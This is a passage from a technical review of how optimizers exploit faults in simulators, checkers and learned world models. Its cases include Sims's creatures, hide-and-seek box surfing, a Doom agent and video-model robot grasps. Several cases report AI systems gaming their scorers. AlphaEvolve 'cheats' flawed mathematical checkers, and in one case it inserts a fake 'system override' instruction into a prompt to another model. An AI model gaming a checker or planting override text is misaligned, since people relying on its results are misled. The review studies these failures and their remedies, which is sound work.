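Here h_true is the horizon that matters in reality, h is the horizon used for planning, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at that planning horizon, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability 1 − q. The first term bounds the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second bounds the loss from trusting a model fitted to little data. The formula shows the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a horizon. For example, planning 10 steps ahead when the true horizon is 100 makes the first term 90 points out of a possible 100.

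Their experiments were more encouraging. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they fitted models to between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, then planned in each model with various discount factors. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests policies on a model fitted to held-back data, did nearly as well as using the best fixed discount for each amount of data.

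These problems favour short horizons because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, and the effects of an early choice soon fade. A parcel robot that looked only three steps ahead would never see the laboratory. The model errors also came only from small samples, so more data would have removed them, unlike a lock that nobody put on the map. Developers of learned world models do often keep rollouts short, but the horizon doesn't have to be the same everywhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it separately for each state, according to the model error that accumulates around that state.

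### Accuracy on past data

The bounds that use δ need the simulator's largest error over all states and actions, which engineers can rarely measure. They usually measure the average error on recorded data, but a new plan may visit states and actions that are rare in that data. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) bounds the planner's loss in terms of this average error. For each policy, it divides how often the policy visits each state-action pair by how often the data contain that pair, and takes the largest ratio. The bound multiplies the average error by the squared horizon and by the mean of two such ratios, one for the new policy and one for the policy it is compared with.

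Suppose a simulator is always wrong in one room and perfect everywhere else. If the room supplied 0.1% of the data, the average error is 0.1%. But a policy that spends half its time in the room gets wrong predictions on half its steps, 500 times the measured rate. Ross and Bagnell expect such cases to be common, because a model may make states look much better than they are where data are scarce, and the planner then chooses plans that lead there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose training a simulator to reduce its error on the policy whose value it gets most wrong, instead of its average error.

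*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how easily a faulty simulator can pass a test on random data. A cart on a track could collect a small reward on the left or head for a larger one on the right, beyond a wall it couldn't get through. The simulator matched the true motion exactly but left out the wall. The acceptance test ran random actions and compared every step with the simulator's prediction. If one random rollout touches the wall with probability r, N rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. With the wall at its farthest position, r was 0.0024, so the faulty simulator passes a test of 100 rollouts 79% of the time and a test of 1,000 rollouts 9% of the time. A planner that used this simulator drove the cart into the wall in every episode, and the cart stayed there. Only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the test could guarantee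 anything.

Abrupt changes, like those at walls, allow a simulator to have errors that random tests are likely to miss. Aguilar Martín proves that if the simulator's predictions and the true motion can both change only at a limited rate, an error of a given size must cover a region of some minimum volume, which random tests have a chance of hitting. The error caused by a missing wall or lock has no such minimum volume.

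Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the new policy on the real system and add the results to the data. Their algorithm takes half of each new batch from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, refits the model, plans again and repeats. The bound then no longer depends on the new policy's own ratio. The algorithm can still fail, but only if no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well. They tested it on a simulated helicopter that stood in for the real system. In each of two hovering tasks, the iterative method gave good control with all three exploration sources they tried, while fitting the model only to data from the exploration source gave good control with just one of the three.

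But the bound still includes the ratio for the competing policy, so the exploration data must cover the places a good policy would go, such as the glass passage that the parcel robot's map shows as a wall.

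## What have optimizers done with faults in hand-written simulators?

The bounds in the last section represent a simulator's error as a number. In a hand-written simulator, people can often trace the error behind a winning plan to one approximation or line of code. The best-known cases come from Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, and others come from game worlds, structural engineering and pure mathematics.

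### Free energy from a simple integration method

A physics engine calculates the forces at one instant, then works out how everything moves until the next. The simplest way is Euler's method, which holds velocity and acceleration constant during each step. Karl Sims used it at first when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked well for typical motion, but its errors built up when things moved fast. Evolution produced creatures that swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts.

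A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity, h the length of a time step, and ω its angular frequency (2π times the number of oscillations per second). Euler's method computes

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

Per unit of mass, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). If you substitute the new values, the terms containing x·v cancel, leaving

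new E = (1 + ω²h²) × E.

A real spring of this kind keeps its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever the weight is. With ωh = 0.1, the gain is 1% per step. After 100 steps, or about one and a half oscillations, the spring has 2.7 times the energy it started with.

The gain per step grows with the square of the frequency. Suppose a simulator takes 100 steps per simulated second and a trial lasts ten seconds.

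| Oscillations per second | Final energy ÷ starting energy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | about 6 million |

Slow movements gain almost no false energy, so the method can look fine in ordinary use. Small body parts are light, so a given force can shake them faster. A swimmer also loses energy to drag, which the spring example leaves out, so twitching would help only once the false gain exceeded that loss. Beyond that point, a slightly faster twitch makes the creature slightly faster, and this kind of gradual reward lets a directed search find a bug quickly.

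The system that Sims eventually published used a more accurate integration method, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme with an adaptive step size. Methods of that order change the spring's energy by only about one part in a million over the same 100 steps. Another fix, which adds almost no computation, is to compute the new position from the new velocity instead of the old one. The spring's energy then fluctuates but does not keep growing, as long as ωh stays below 2.

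### Long time steps and missed collisions

Nick Cheney and his team evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to each creature, using shorter steps for creatures with many cells, which were treated as less stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upward, and the creatures moved across the floor by vibrating.

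The push adds energy for much the same reason as Euler's method. Suppose the corrective force acts like a stiff spring with stiffness k, and a cell of mass m lands at speed v. The cell can travel up to v·h into the ground in one time step before the spring acts. The spring then holds up to ½k(vh)² of energy that no muscle supplied. As a fraction of the cell's landing energy, ½mv², this is kh²/m, or ω²h² again, where ω is now the frequency at which the cell would bounce on the contact spring. A step ten times as long can therefore add a hundred times as much energy. Friction and damping normally remove more energy than the engine adds, so the trick works only when steps are long.

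In this case the plan also controlled how accurate the simulator was. The simulator used short time steps for larger creatures, so an engineer who tested it on them would probably have found nothing wrong. The team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the time step was calculated.

Other collision bugs were less gradual. Some of Sims's jumping creatures struck two of their own corners together in a particular way, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to go around obstacles, and the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical face. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine. (Simulated navigation agents that slide along walls are a milder relative.)

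### A force with nothing to push against

Some faults are deliberate shortcuts that are harmless until someone uses them in an unusual place. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The hiders earned a point when all were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

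After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to start using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned what the researchers called box surfing. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter.

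It works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is standing on the ground. A person walks by pushing backward on the floor, which pushes them forward. A person standing on a box can't drag it along this way, because the box exerts an equal and opposite force on them. In the simulator, the force on the agent has no opposite, so an agent that grabs the box beneath it pulls the box and itself across the floor. The shortcut makes little difference while agents stay on the ground, since a real floor would supply a similar force.

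Somebody who had inspected the agents after 200 million games would have seen no sign of this. OpenAI wrote of the agents' strategies that there were "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub lists other surprises from the project. Hiders got rid of ramps altogether by abusing the contact physics, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. (Hiders also sometimes ran away endlessly with a box when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, but a real runner could do that too, so the objective was at fault.)

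The hiders eventually countered box surfing, with no change to the physics, by locking every box before they built their shelter. Their average reward still kept falling, and Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Nobody planned to build these agents, so their true value is hypothetical, but if we imagine box surfing carried out for real, it is a clear case of simulator exploitation.

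### Checkerboards that look stiff

The fault can also lie in a standard approximation that engineers have good reason to use. In topology optimization, a computer divides the space available for a part into small squares and chooses which ones to fill with material, usually so that the part deforms as little as possible under a load while using a fixed amount of material. A finite-element program scores each layout by calculating how the corners of the squares move and using a simple formula to estimate the movement between them.

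These optimizers often produce regions where solid and empty squares alternate like a chessboard. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so a real part made this way would have no strength there, but the finite-element program calculates that the pattern is very stiff.

When a large checkerboard region is stretched evenly, its computed stiffness is exactly half that of solid material. Each corner point belongs to two solid squares, diagonally opposite each other. In a real material, the strain would concentrate at that point and the squares would separate. In the program, the only way to relieve a square is to move its corners, and moving a corner to relax one square strains the opposite one by the same amount. Because elastic energy rises with the strain squared, an uneven split always takes more energy than an even one. Every solid square therefore carries as much load as it would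 in solid material, and the solid squares fill half the region.

A layout that uses half the material can have at most half the stiffness of solid material in a single direction, for example with solid bars running along the load. The optimizer's checkerboard appears to reach that limit in every direction at once. For a flat sheet that is half empty and equally stiff in all directions, a theoretical limit called the Hashin–Shtrikman bound allows only a quarter, so the checkerboard's apparent stiffness is twice what is possible.

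The size of the squares does not enter into this calculation, so an engineer who reruns the optimization on a finer grid gets a finer checkerboard. The engineer can expose the error by cutting each square of the finished layout into many smaller elements and scoring the layout again, because the computed stiffness then drops. This in effect uses the finer grid as a held-out simulator.

One remedy is to use elements with extra points along their sides, which let the sides bend and so come closer to what a real corner would do. Long, Loveday and Groenwold studied how the computed stiffness of a checkerboard depends on the element type and the integration scheme. Elements with extra points take more computation, and they don't guarantee a stable layout when combined with some ways of describing the material's density.

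The other common remedy is a filter, which replaces the density of each square with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. If each square keeps half of its own density and takes an eighth from each of its four side neighbours, a solid square surrounded by empty ones and an empty square surrounded by solid ones both get a density of 0.5, so the checkerboard becomes an even grey. Programs usually penalize grey material, for instance by making stiffness proportional to the cube of density. Under that rule, the pattern's computed stiffness falls from a half to an eighth (0.5 cubed) of the solid material's, and the optimizer no longer favours it.

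A filter changes which layouts the optimizer can propose but leaves the faulty element as it was. The drawback is that it also blurs real struts that are only a square or two wide.

### Loose arithmetic and loose checks

Computer arithmetic can produce larger errors than Euler's method. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where each plane hooks onto a cable that runs around two drums. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulation. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, and such numbers roll over to zero, as 65,536 does in a 16-bit integer. The simulator therefore recorded zero force on the aircraft, cable and pilot, and gave a perfect score to what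 would have been a terrible landing.

Mathematicians have recently met the same problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects, and a checker written by the user scores what they find. The checker corresponds to the simulator, and the true value is the object's mathematical score, which is exactly defined.

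In their first problem, the team wanted a function that overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. An earlier proof showed that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The checker estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. A numerical integral samples a function only at certain points, so a function that is almost zero at those points and large between them could seem to have almost no area, and dividing by the square of that area could give an enormous ratio. The team say that they would now allow only step functions of limited height with steps of fixed width, which a program can integrate exactly. This approach had worked on their similar problems.

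A second failure came when AlphaEvolve was asked to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a network for each density of connections, tracing that curve with 100 example networks. The checker plotted the examples as points, joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with less area being better. But the true curve bulges upward between its corners, so a straight line can run below it. For example, the corners at connection densities of 1/2 and 2/3 have triangle densities of 0 and 2/9. Halfway along the line between them the triangle density is 0.111, but no network with that connection density can go below 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which gave it less area than the known optimum.

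To fix this, the team relied on the fact that the true curve never falls as connections increase and never rises with a slope greater than 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area that lies beneath every one of these lines. This area can be larger than the area under the true curve, but never smaller. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

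The team guarded against similar tricks elsewhere.

| Task | Weakness of a loose check | Tighter check |
|---|---|---|
| A convex polygon in which each corner has four others at equal distance | Corners in almost the same place have almost equal distances | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Cylinders that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit numerical inaccuracies | Require every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide |
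| The largest sofa that fits around a corner | The sofa can cut through a wall between two checked positions | Count only the parts that provably stay in the corridor throughout |

AlphaEvolve actually used the polygon loophole. The first checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same spot. The sofa checker has the same weakness that let Cheney's robots sink into the floor. Both programs check only separate moments and miss what happens between them.

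The tightened checkers for the networks and the sofas still make errors, but only errors that lower a score. For the best three-dimensional sofa, the provable volume is 1.81, while the team estimates the actual volume at 1.84. Searching harder can't turn this kind of error into a false success, but a good construction may lose out because the checker can't prove how good it is. Tightening a checker this way would be much harder for a model of a real robot, because it requires a proven limit on how wrong the model can be.

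Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it is slow. On one problem the team compared a fast checker that used rounded floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a way to combine fast search with exact checking. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that ran for about five hours at a time with ordinary rounding. Afterwards the researchers checked the final solution with a method the search had never used for scoring. They converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that could not make the result look better.

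Other loopholes had nothing to do with numerical error, so exact arithmetic would not have prevented them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a quantity that falls as a certain geometric procedure goes on. Some early candidates used a count of the objects the procedure had created so far, which tracks how long the procedure has run but gives no information about the geometry. When Georgiev and colleagues had a cheap language model answer questions in a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve got a perfect score with a question that began with a fake "system override" ordering the model to tell the truth.

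### After the repairs

Once a simulator is patched, the same optimizer that exploited it often finds the kind of solution people wanted in the first place, so a loophole is no reason to give up on the search. After Sims fixed his engine, evolution produced creatures that paddled with flippers, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. The NERO robots walked around the walls. With a tightened checker, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the largest possible sofa for the classic corner, and its three-dimensional sofa was larger than two earlier candidates, whose volumes were about 1.74 and 1.77. Across all 67 problems, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports small improvements on the best known solution for 23 and equally good solutions for another 36.

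Fixing a simulator can take several patches, and people sometimes give up first. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at a single point. Presumably nobody had tested the model there, since real atoms never get that close. The physicists patched the model to forbid this arrangement, but the algorithm found another with very low energy that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

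Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with mutations, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. Ofria made the test more realistic by switching to random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped but did not stop the climb, because organisms then evolved that used the abilities that sped up copying only some of the time. One that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying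 rates along each family line and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Feldt's work on aircraft led him to propose deliberately using evolution to find bugs in software. Developers can use an optimizer's exploits to find a simulator's errors, provided that someone checks the winning plans before anyone relies on them.

### How strong the evidence is

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that optimizers exploit simulator errors, and that they do so in unrelated programs with quite different faults. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Only some of the 32 anecdotes involve a simulator error, and Lehman and colleagues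 think the most common surprise probably comes from a badly chosen objective.

Most of these accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and some describe work from decades earlier. A few have outside support. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, for example, Sims points to a video with outtakes of his creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

These cases are also biased in the other direction, because people noticed them when the results were absurd, appeared suspiciously early, or beat a proven limit. An exploit that made a normal-looking gait 5% faster would have shown none of these signs, and unless someone built the robot, it would have been counted as a success. Even the "legitimate" swimmers that Sims got after his repairs are legitimate only in the sense that they looked right to people who watched them.

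The AlphaEvolve study is better evidence in some ways. Georgiev and colleagues report every problem they tried, including the failures, and where an exact answer is known, there is no doubt whether a score was false. But they don't report how many of the 67 problems had an exploit, and they wrote many of the checkers with cheating in mind. The number of exploits that remained would therefore depend as much on how carefully the checkers were written as on the optimizer.

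## What happens when the simulator is itself learned from data?

When an optimizer exploits a world model, the fault usually lies in gaps in the recordings the model was trained on, rather than in a faulty integration method or a forgotten lock. Developers usually fix this by recording more data.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks and compared its predictions with what actually happened. The errors clustered where recordings were sparse, especially around the edges of the region the recorded behaviour had visited. In an unfamiliar maze, such a model can show the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data. In the game Pong, the predicted ball could jump back into play after a point. The video looks smooth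 throughout, and researchers call such convincing but false predictions hallucinations.

### How a policy drifts away from the data

Suppose a developer records a robot arm picking up cups, fits a world model to the recordings, and trains a policy inside the model. At first the policy behaves much like the arm in the recordings, so the model's predictions are accurate. Training then changes the policy a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the predicted reward. Some of these changes are real improvements. Others take the arm into positions that few recordings cover, where nothing in the fitting process kept the predictions accurate.

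As with the phantom wall and the missing lock, training steers the policy only toward errors that make an action look better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual grip holds the cup, the policy learns to use that grip more often. More of the next batch of rollouts then passes through the region that the recordings cover poorly, and training pushes the policy further into it. Nothing corrects the model because no new recordings are added during this process.

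Suppose the model predicts that each grip will succeed as often as it did in the recordings. One grip works 80% of the time and appears a thousand times, so its estimate is nearly exact. A hundred other grips each work half the time and appear only five times each. There is a 96% chance that at least one of these poorer grips succeeded in all five of its recorded attempts. The policy would then switch from the 80% grip to one whose predicted success rate is 100% but whose true rate is 50%. This is the optimizer's curse, and the errors are largest where there is the least data. Ten attempts with the chosen grip on the real arm would almost always expose the mistake.

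Long rollouts add a second problem, because each predicted frame becomes the input for the next prediction. A small early error can therefore move the rollout away from the training data even if the policy's actions are ordinary.

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach and colleagues trained policies for simulated walking and swimming robots inside learned neural-network models. When they used a single model, the policies overfitted to it, and their predicted performance kept improving while their performance in the actual task stalled or got worse. The researchers attributed this to policies exploiting regions where the model had too little data, so they trained each policy against an ensemble of separately fitted models.

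### A Doom player that survived only in the model

The best-known case is *World Models*, also from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted a model that predicted a compressed version of the next image and whether the player had died. Then they evolved a controller entirely inside the model and moved it to the actual game.

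The model gave a probability distribution over several possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always produced the most likely image.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
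| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, where the model was nearly deterministic, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. The model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to dodge in training. At any given moment in the recordings, a monster is much more likely to do nothing than to launch a fireball, so a model that keeps choosing the most likely continuation never produces a launch.

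In early experiments the agents also exploited the model more actively. Some moved so that the monsters didn't shoot, and when a fireball began to form, they moved in a way that made it fade. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that their controller received the model's internal state as an input, which gave it something like access to the game engine's memory. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, so even a small, simple policy can exploit a learned model in this way.

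Raising the temperature made the model's game harder and less predictable. Fireballs appeared, and a trick that depended on one wrong prediction no longer worked reliably. At 1.15 the agent did better in the actual game than in the model. At 1.30 the added randomness seems to have made the model's game too hard, and the actual score fell. Someone choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the actual game to find the best setting.

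### Short rollouts

A year later, Janner and colleagues reported in *When to Trust Your Model* that their policies hardly exploited the learned model. They too trained simulated robots, but they kept the model's rollouts short. Each rollout started from a state the robot had actually visited and ran for between 1 and 25 steps, in tasks that lasted up to 1,000. A separate learned estimate supplied the value of later steps. The policies' returns in the model were highly correlated with their returns in the actual task, which the model tended to underestimate.

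This fits the explanation of drift, because in a few steps a policy can't travel far from the recorded states and prediction errors have little time to build up. The method also kept adding recordings from the latest policy and used an ensemble, so short rollouts aren't the only reason it worked. Short rollouts also don't show how a long plan turns out, so the policy depends on the value estimate for that, and the estimate can be wrong too.

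Language models can serve as world models for text-based tasks, and the same trade-off appears there. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a language model play text-adventure games repeatedly and read the logs of its earlier attempts, which raised its scores. They then wanted to train this improvement into the model's weights so that it would no longer need the logs. For some versions of the training data, they generated the game's replies with the same model under a different prompt.

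In one simulated round of the game Detective, the player entered the command "dance" while in a closet. The world model generated the reply "You can't dance here", then a message that the score had gone up by ten points. The player treated the points as evidence that amusing actions raise the score, and next entered "sing". In another round, the world model ended its description of the closet with a command to pick up the pistol there, so it had made the player's move as well.

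These are two selected examples, and Gou and colleagues do not estimate how common such errors were, but they did compare rollouts of different lengths. In Detective, training on simulated games of up to 100 decisions preserved 19% of the improvement that the logs had brought. Training on two decisions with one generated reply between them preserved 68%, and training on single decisions, with no world model, preserved 87%. Averaged over five games, the two-decision version preserved 57% and the single-decision version 84%. In Acorncourt, however, the two-decision version preserved 171% (the trained model did better than the one with the logs), against 83% for single decisions.

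### Video models that turn a miss into a grasp

Robotics developers now build world models from video generators. Given an image of the scene and a sequence of motor commands, the model generates a video of what the robot would do. Robot recordings are expensive to collect, so these models are often trained on few of them. *Most of the Way There* (2026), for example, describes adapting a general-purpose video model to two robots using about 65 hours of robot video.

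*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven such models predict real events. The researchers recorded 335 episodes in which robots or human hands picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model received the first image and the recorded movements and had to generate the rest of the video, which the researchers could check against the real outcome. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty, while the generated video shows it lifting the fruit.

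Five of the models were tested on the AgiBot G2 robot. Over full episodes of about two minutes, the best model scored 60 out of 100 for getting the physical outcomes right, and the other four scored between 33 and 42. About 40% of the attempts in these episodes fail, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would get roughly 60% of them right.

The models predicted the position of the robot arm much better than that of the object. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm and 45 for the object, while IRASim scored 79 and 29. An engineer watching such a video sees the arm follow its commands faithfully, which makes it easier to believe what the video wrongly shows happening to the fruit.

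No optimizer chose these movements, so the test measures the models' ordinary errors, before an optimizer searches for errors that make a plan look good. The scores also treat false successes and false failures alike, so they don't show which are more common. There is good reason to expect more false successes, because most robot recordings are demonstrations, and people usually keep the ones that worked. Duan and colleagues designed their data with this in mind.

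If a world model can't distinguish a good grip from one that is a centimetre off, it can only reproduce the outcomes in its training data at the rate they occur there. It would therefore predict failures at that rate even for a policy whose attempts really fail 40% of the time.

| Failures in the training data | Success rate in the model | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures |
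|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 38% of attempts | 3% of attempts |
| 20% | 80% | 32% | 12% |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 24% |

With 5% failures in the training data, false successes are about thirteen times as common as false failures. Adding failed attempts corrects this bias toward success, and in the bottom row the overall success rate is also right. But the model still doesn't distinguish good grips from bad ones, so it can't help choose between them. If it always generates the most likely outcome instead of drawing one at random, it shows a success every time in all three rows, just as the Doom monsters never fired.

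A policy trained in this model earns as much for a careless grip as for an accurate one. If the careless grip is slightly faster, training will favour it. (The same bias inflates scores when developers use world models as test beds for ranking robots.)

Duan and colleagues therefore built their own AgiBot training data so that about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy. A model needs examples of misses to learn the difference between a good grip and a bad one.

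### Retraining on the planner's own failures

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) found that their planner, RP1, exploited grasps that happened only in its world model's predictions. RP1 starts with a plan of doing nothing and revises it eight times. Before each revision, the world model predicts where the current plan leads, and a second network estimates how far that result is from the goal. Sommer and Schilling trained RP1 by following gradients through a fixed world model, towards plans with better predicted results.

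In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to move a cube to a target position. Inspecting the failures, they found that LeWM, one of the two world models they used, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. They note that better search can't fix this, because the model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

Running few rollouts per decision does not prevent a planner from exploiting a model's errors if an optimizer trained the planner against that same model. RP1 needs only 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competing planner, but it did most of its searching during training, over many thousands of plans. The trained network kept whatever behaviors had scored well in the model, including any that scored well because of the model's errors.

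Sommer and Schilling then ran the trained planner in the actual task, collected 3,600 episodes including the failures, and mixed them in equal parts with the original expert recordings. They retrained the world model on the mixture and the planner on the new model. Ross and Bagnell analysed a similar remedy, which also draws half of each batch from the current policy.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Rounds of retraining |
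|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 1 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 2 |

These percentages overstate how well every planner does, because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the episodes. As a share of the remaining 44%, success rose from 83% to 89% with LeWM and from 67% to 85% with PLDM. Each training run's score comes from 150 test episodes, so the LeWM gain amounts to three or four episodes and could partly be luck. The PLDM gain, about twelve episodes, is more convincing. A second round made almost no difference to LeWM's success in validation (92.75% against 93.00%).

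Sommer and Schilling report that imaginary grasps became much rarer in LeWM, but say that predicting when exploitation will return is an open problem. The "actual task" here runs in the benchmark's hand-written physics engine, so the retraining corrected the world model towards another simulator and involved no physical arm.

### Training robot policies despite hallucinations

Two other projects assume that the world model will hallucinate and try to limit the damage. Both train vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies first learn to imitate demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning, which would take a great many trials on real hardware.

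Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, let the policy practise in a video world model instead and changed three things.

- To generate each new piece of video, the model uses the first real image of the episode as well as the latest predicted ones, so that the scene has a fixed reference and drifts less. During training, the researchers also added noise to the recent images, to prepare the model for its own imperfect output.
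- Some rollouts start from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail. A rollout from the beginning of the task can go wrong long before the gripper reaches the object, and then show a success where the real attempt failed. Starting late leaves fewer steps to predict, as in Janner and colleagues' method.
- Halfway through, the researchers run the improved policy in the actual task and retrain the world model on what it does.

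They tested the method mainly on LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks that Yu also used. The method raised the average success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of recorded attempts, 2,500 per group of tasks, reached 44.6%, and an earlier world-model method, WMPO, reached 50.9%. On physical robots, with 90 trials each, success rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise AgileX arm.

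One comparison tests the drift explanation directly. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the researchers trained a world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, and the resulting robot policy succeeded 75.8% of the time. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this to only 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from which policy collected it. The training curves are consistent with this. Before the retraining, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the actual task lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved closer together.

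Hansen and Wang saw something similar when they adapted their world model to ten new tasks, using 50 recordings per task. Recordings of random actions didn't improve planning, which scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 without any new recordings. With recordings of people playing, it scored 0.36. They ran only three test episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but random actions evidently don't lead to the situations that a competent plan goes through.

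Retraining requires new attempts in the actual task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to do without them by training another network to grade each short clip of generated video for hallucination, from 0 for reliable to 1 for badly wrong. To produce examples for this grader, they generated clips from recorded actions and compared them with what the camera had filmed, using measures of visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a clip becomes

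adjusted reward = (1 − α·H) × reward

where H is the clip's hallucination score and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a success in a clip graded 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO and 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the retraining halfway through. Because that version omitted retraining, the 2.8-point lead over it does not mean that grading clips works better than retraining. On a physical G1 humanoid, success rose from 27 to 32 in 40 trials (67.5% to 80.0%). A difference that small could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary.

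The formula also limits the penalty's effect. At α = 0.3, the value that worked best on two of the three groups, a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward, while a failure earns nothing. The policy therefore learns to prefer a reliable success to a doubtful one, but it still gains from a doubtful success when it would otherwise fail. Raising α to 1 removes the reward from a clip graded 1, but it worked less well on two of the groups, presumably because it also discarded useful practice in clips with harmless visual flaws.

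A policy can exploit the grader, as it can any other learned scorer. If the world model renders a missed grasp as a clean, smooth lift, the clip may look fine by most of the measures that went into the grades, and a policy that trains against the grader for long enough can learn to produce such clips.

### Molecules and water

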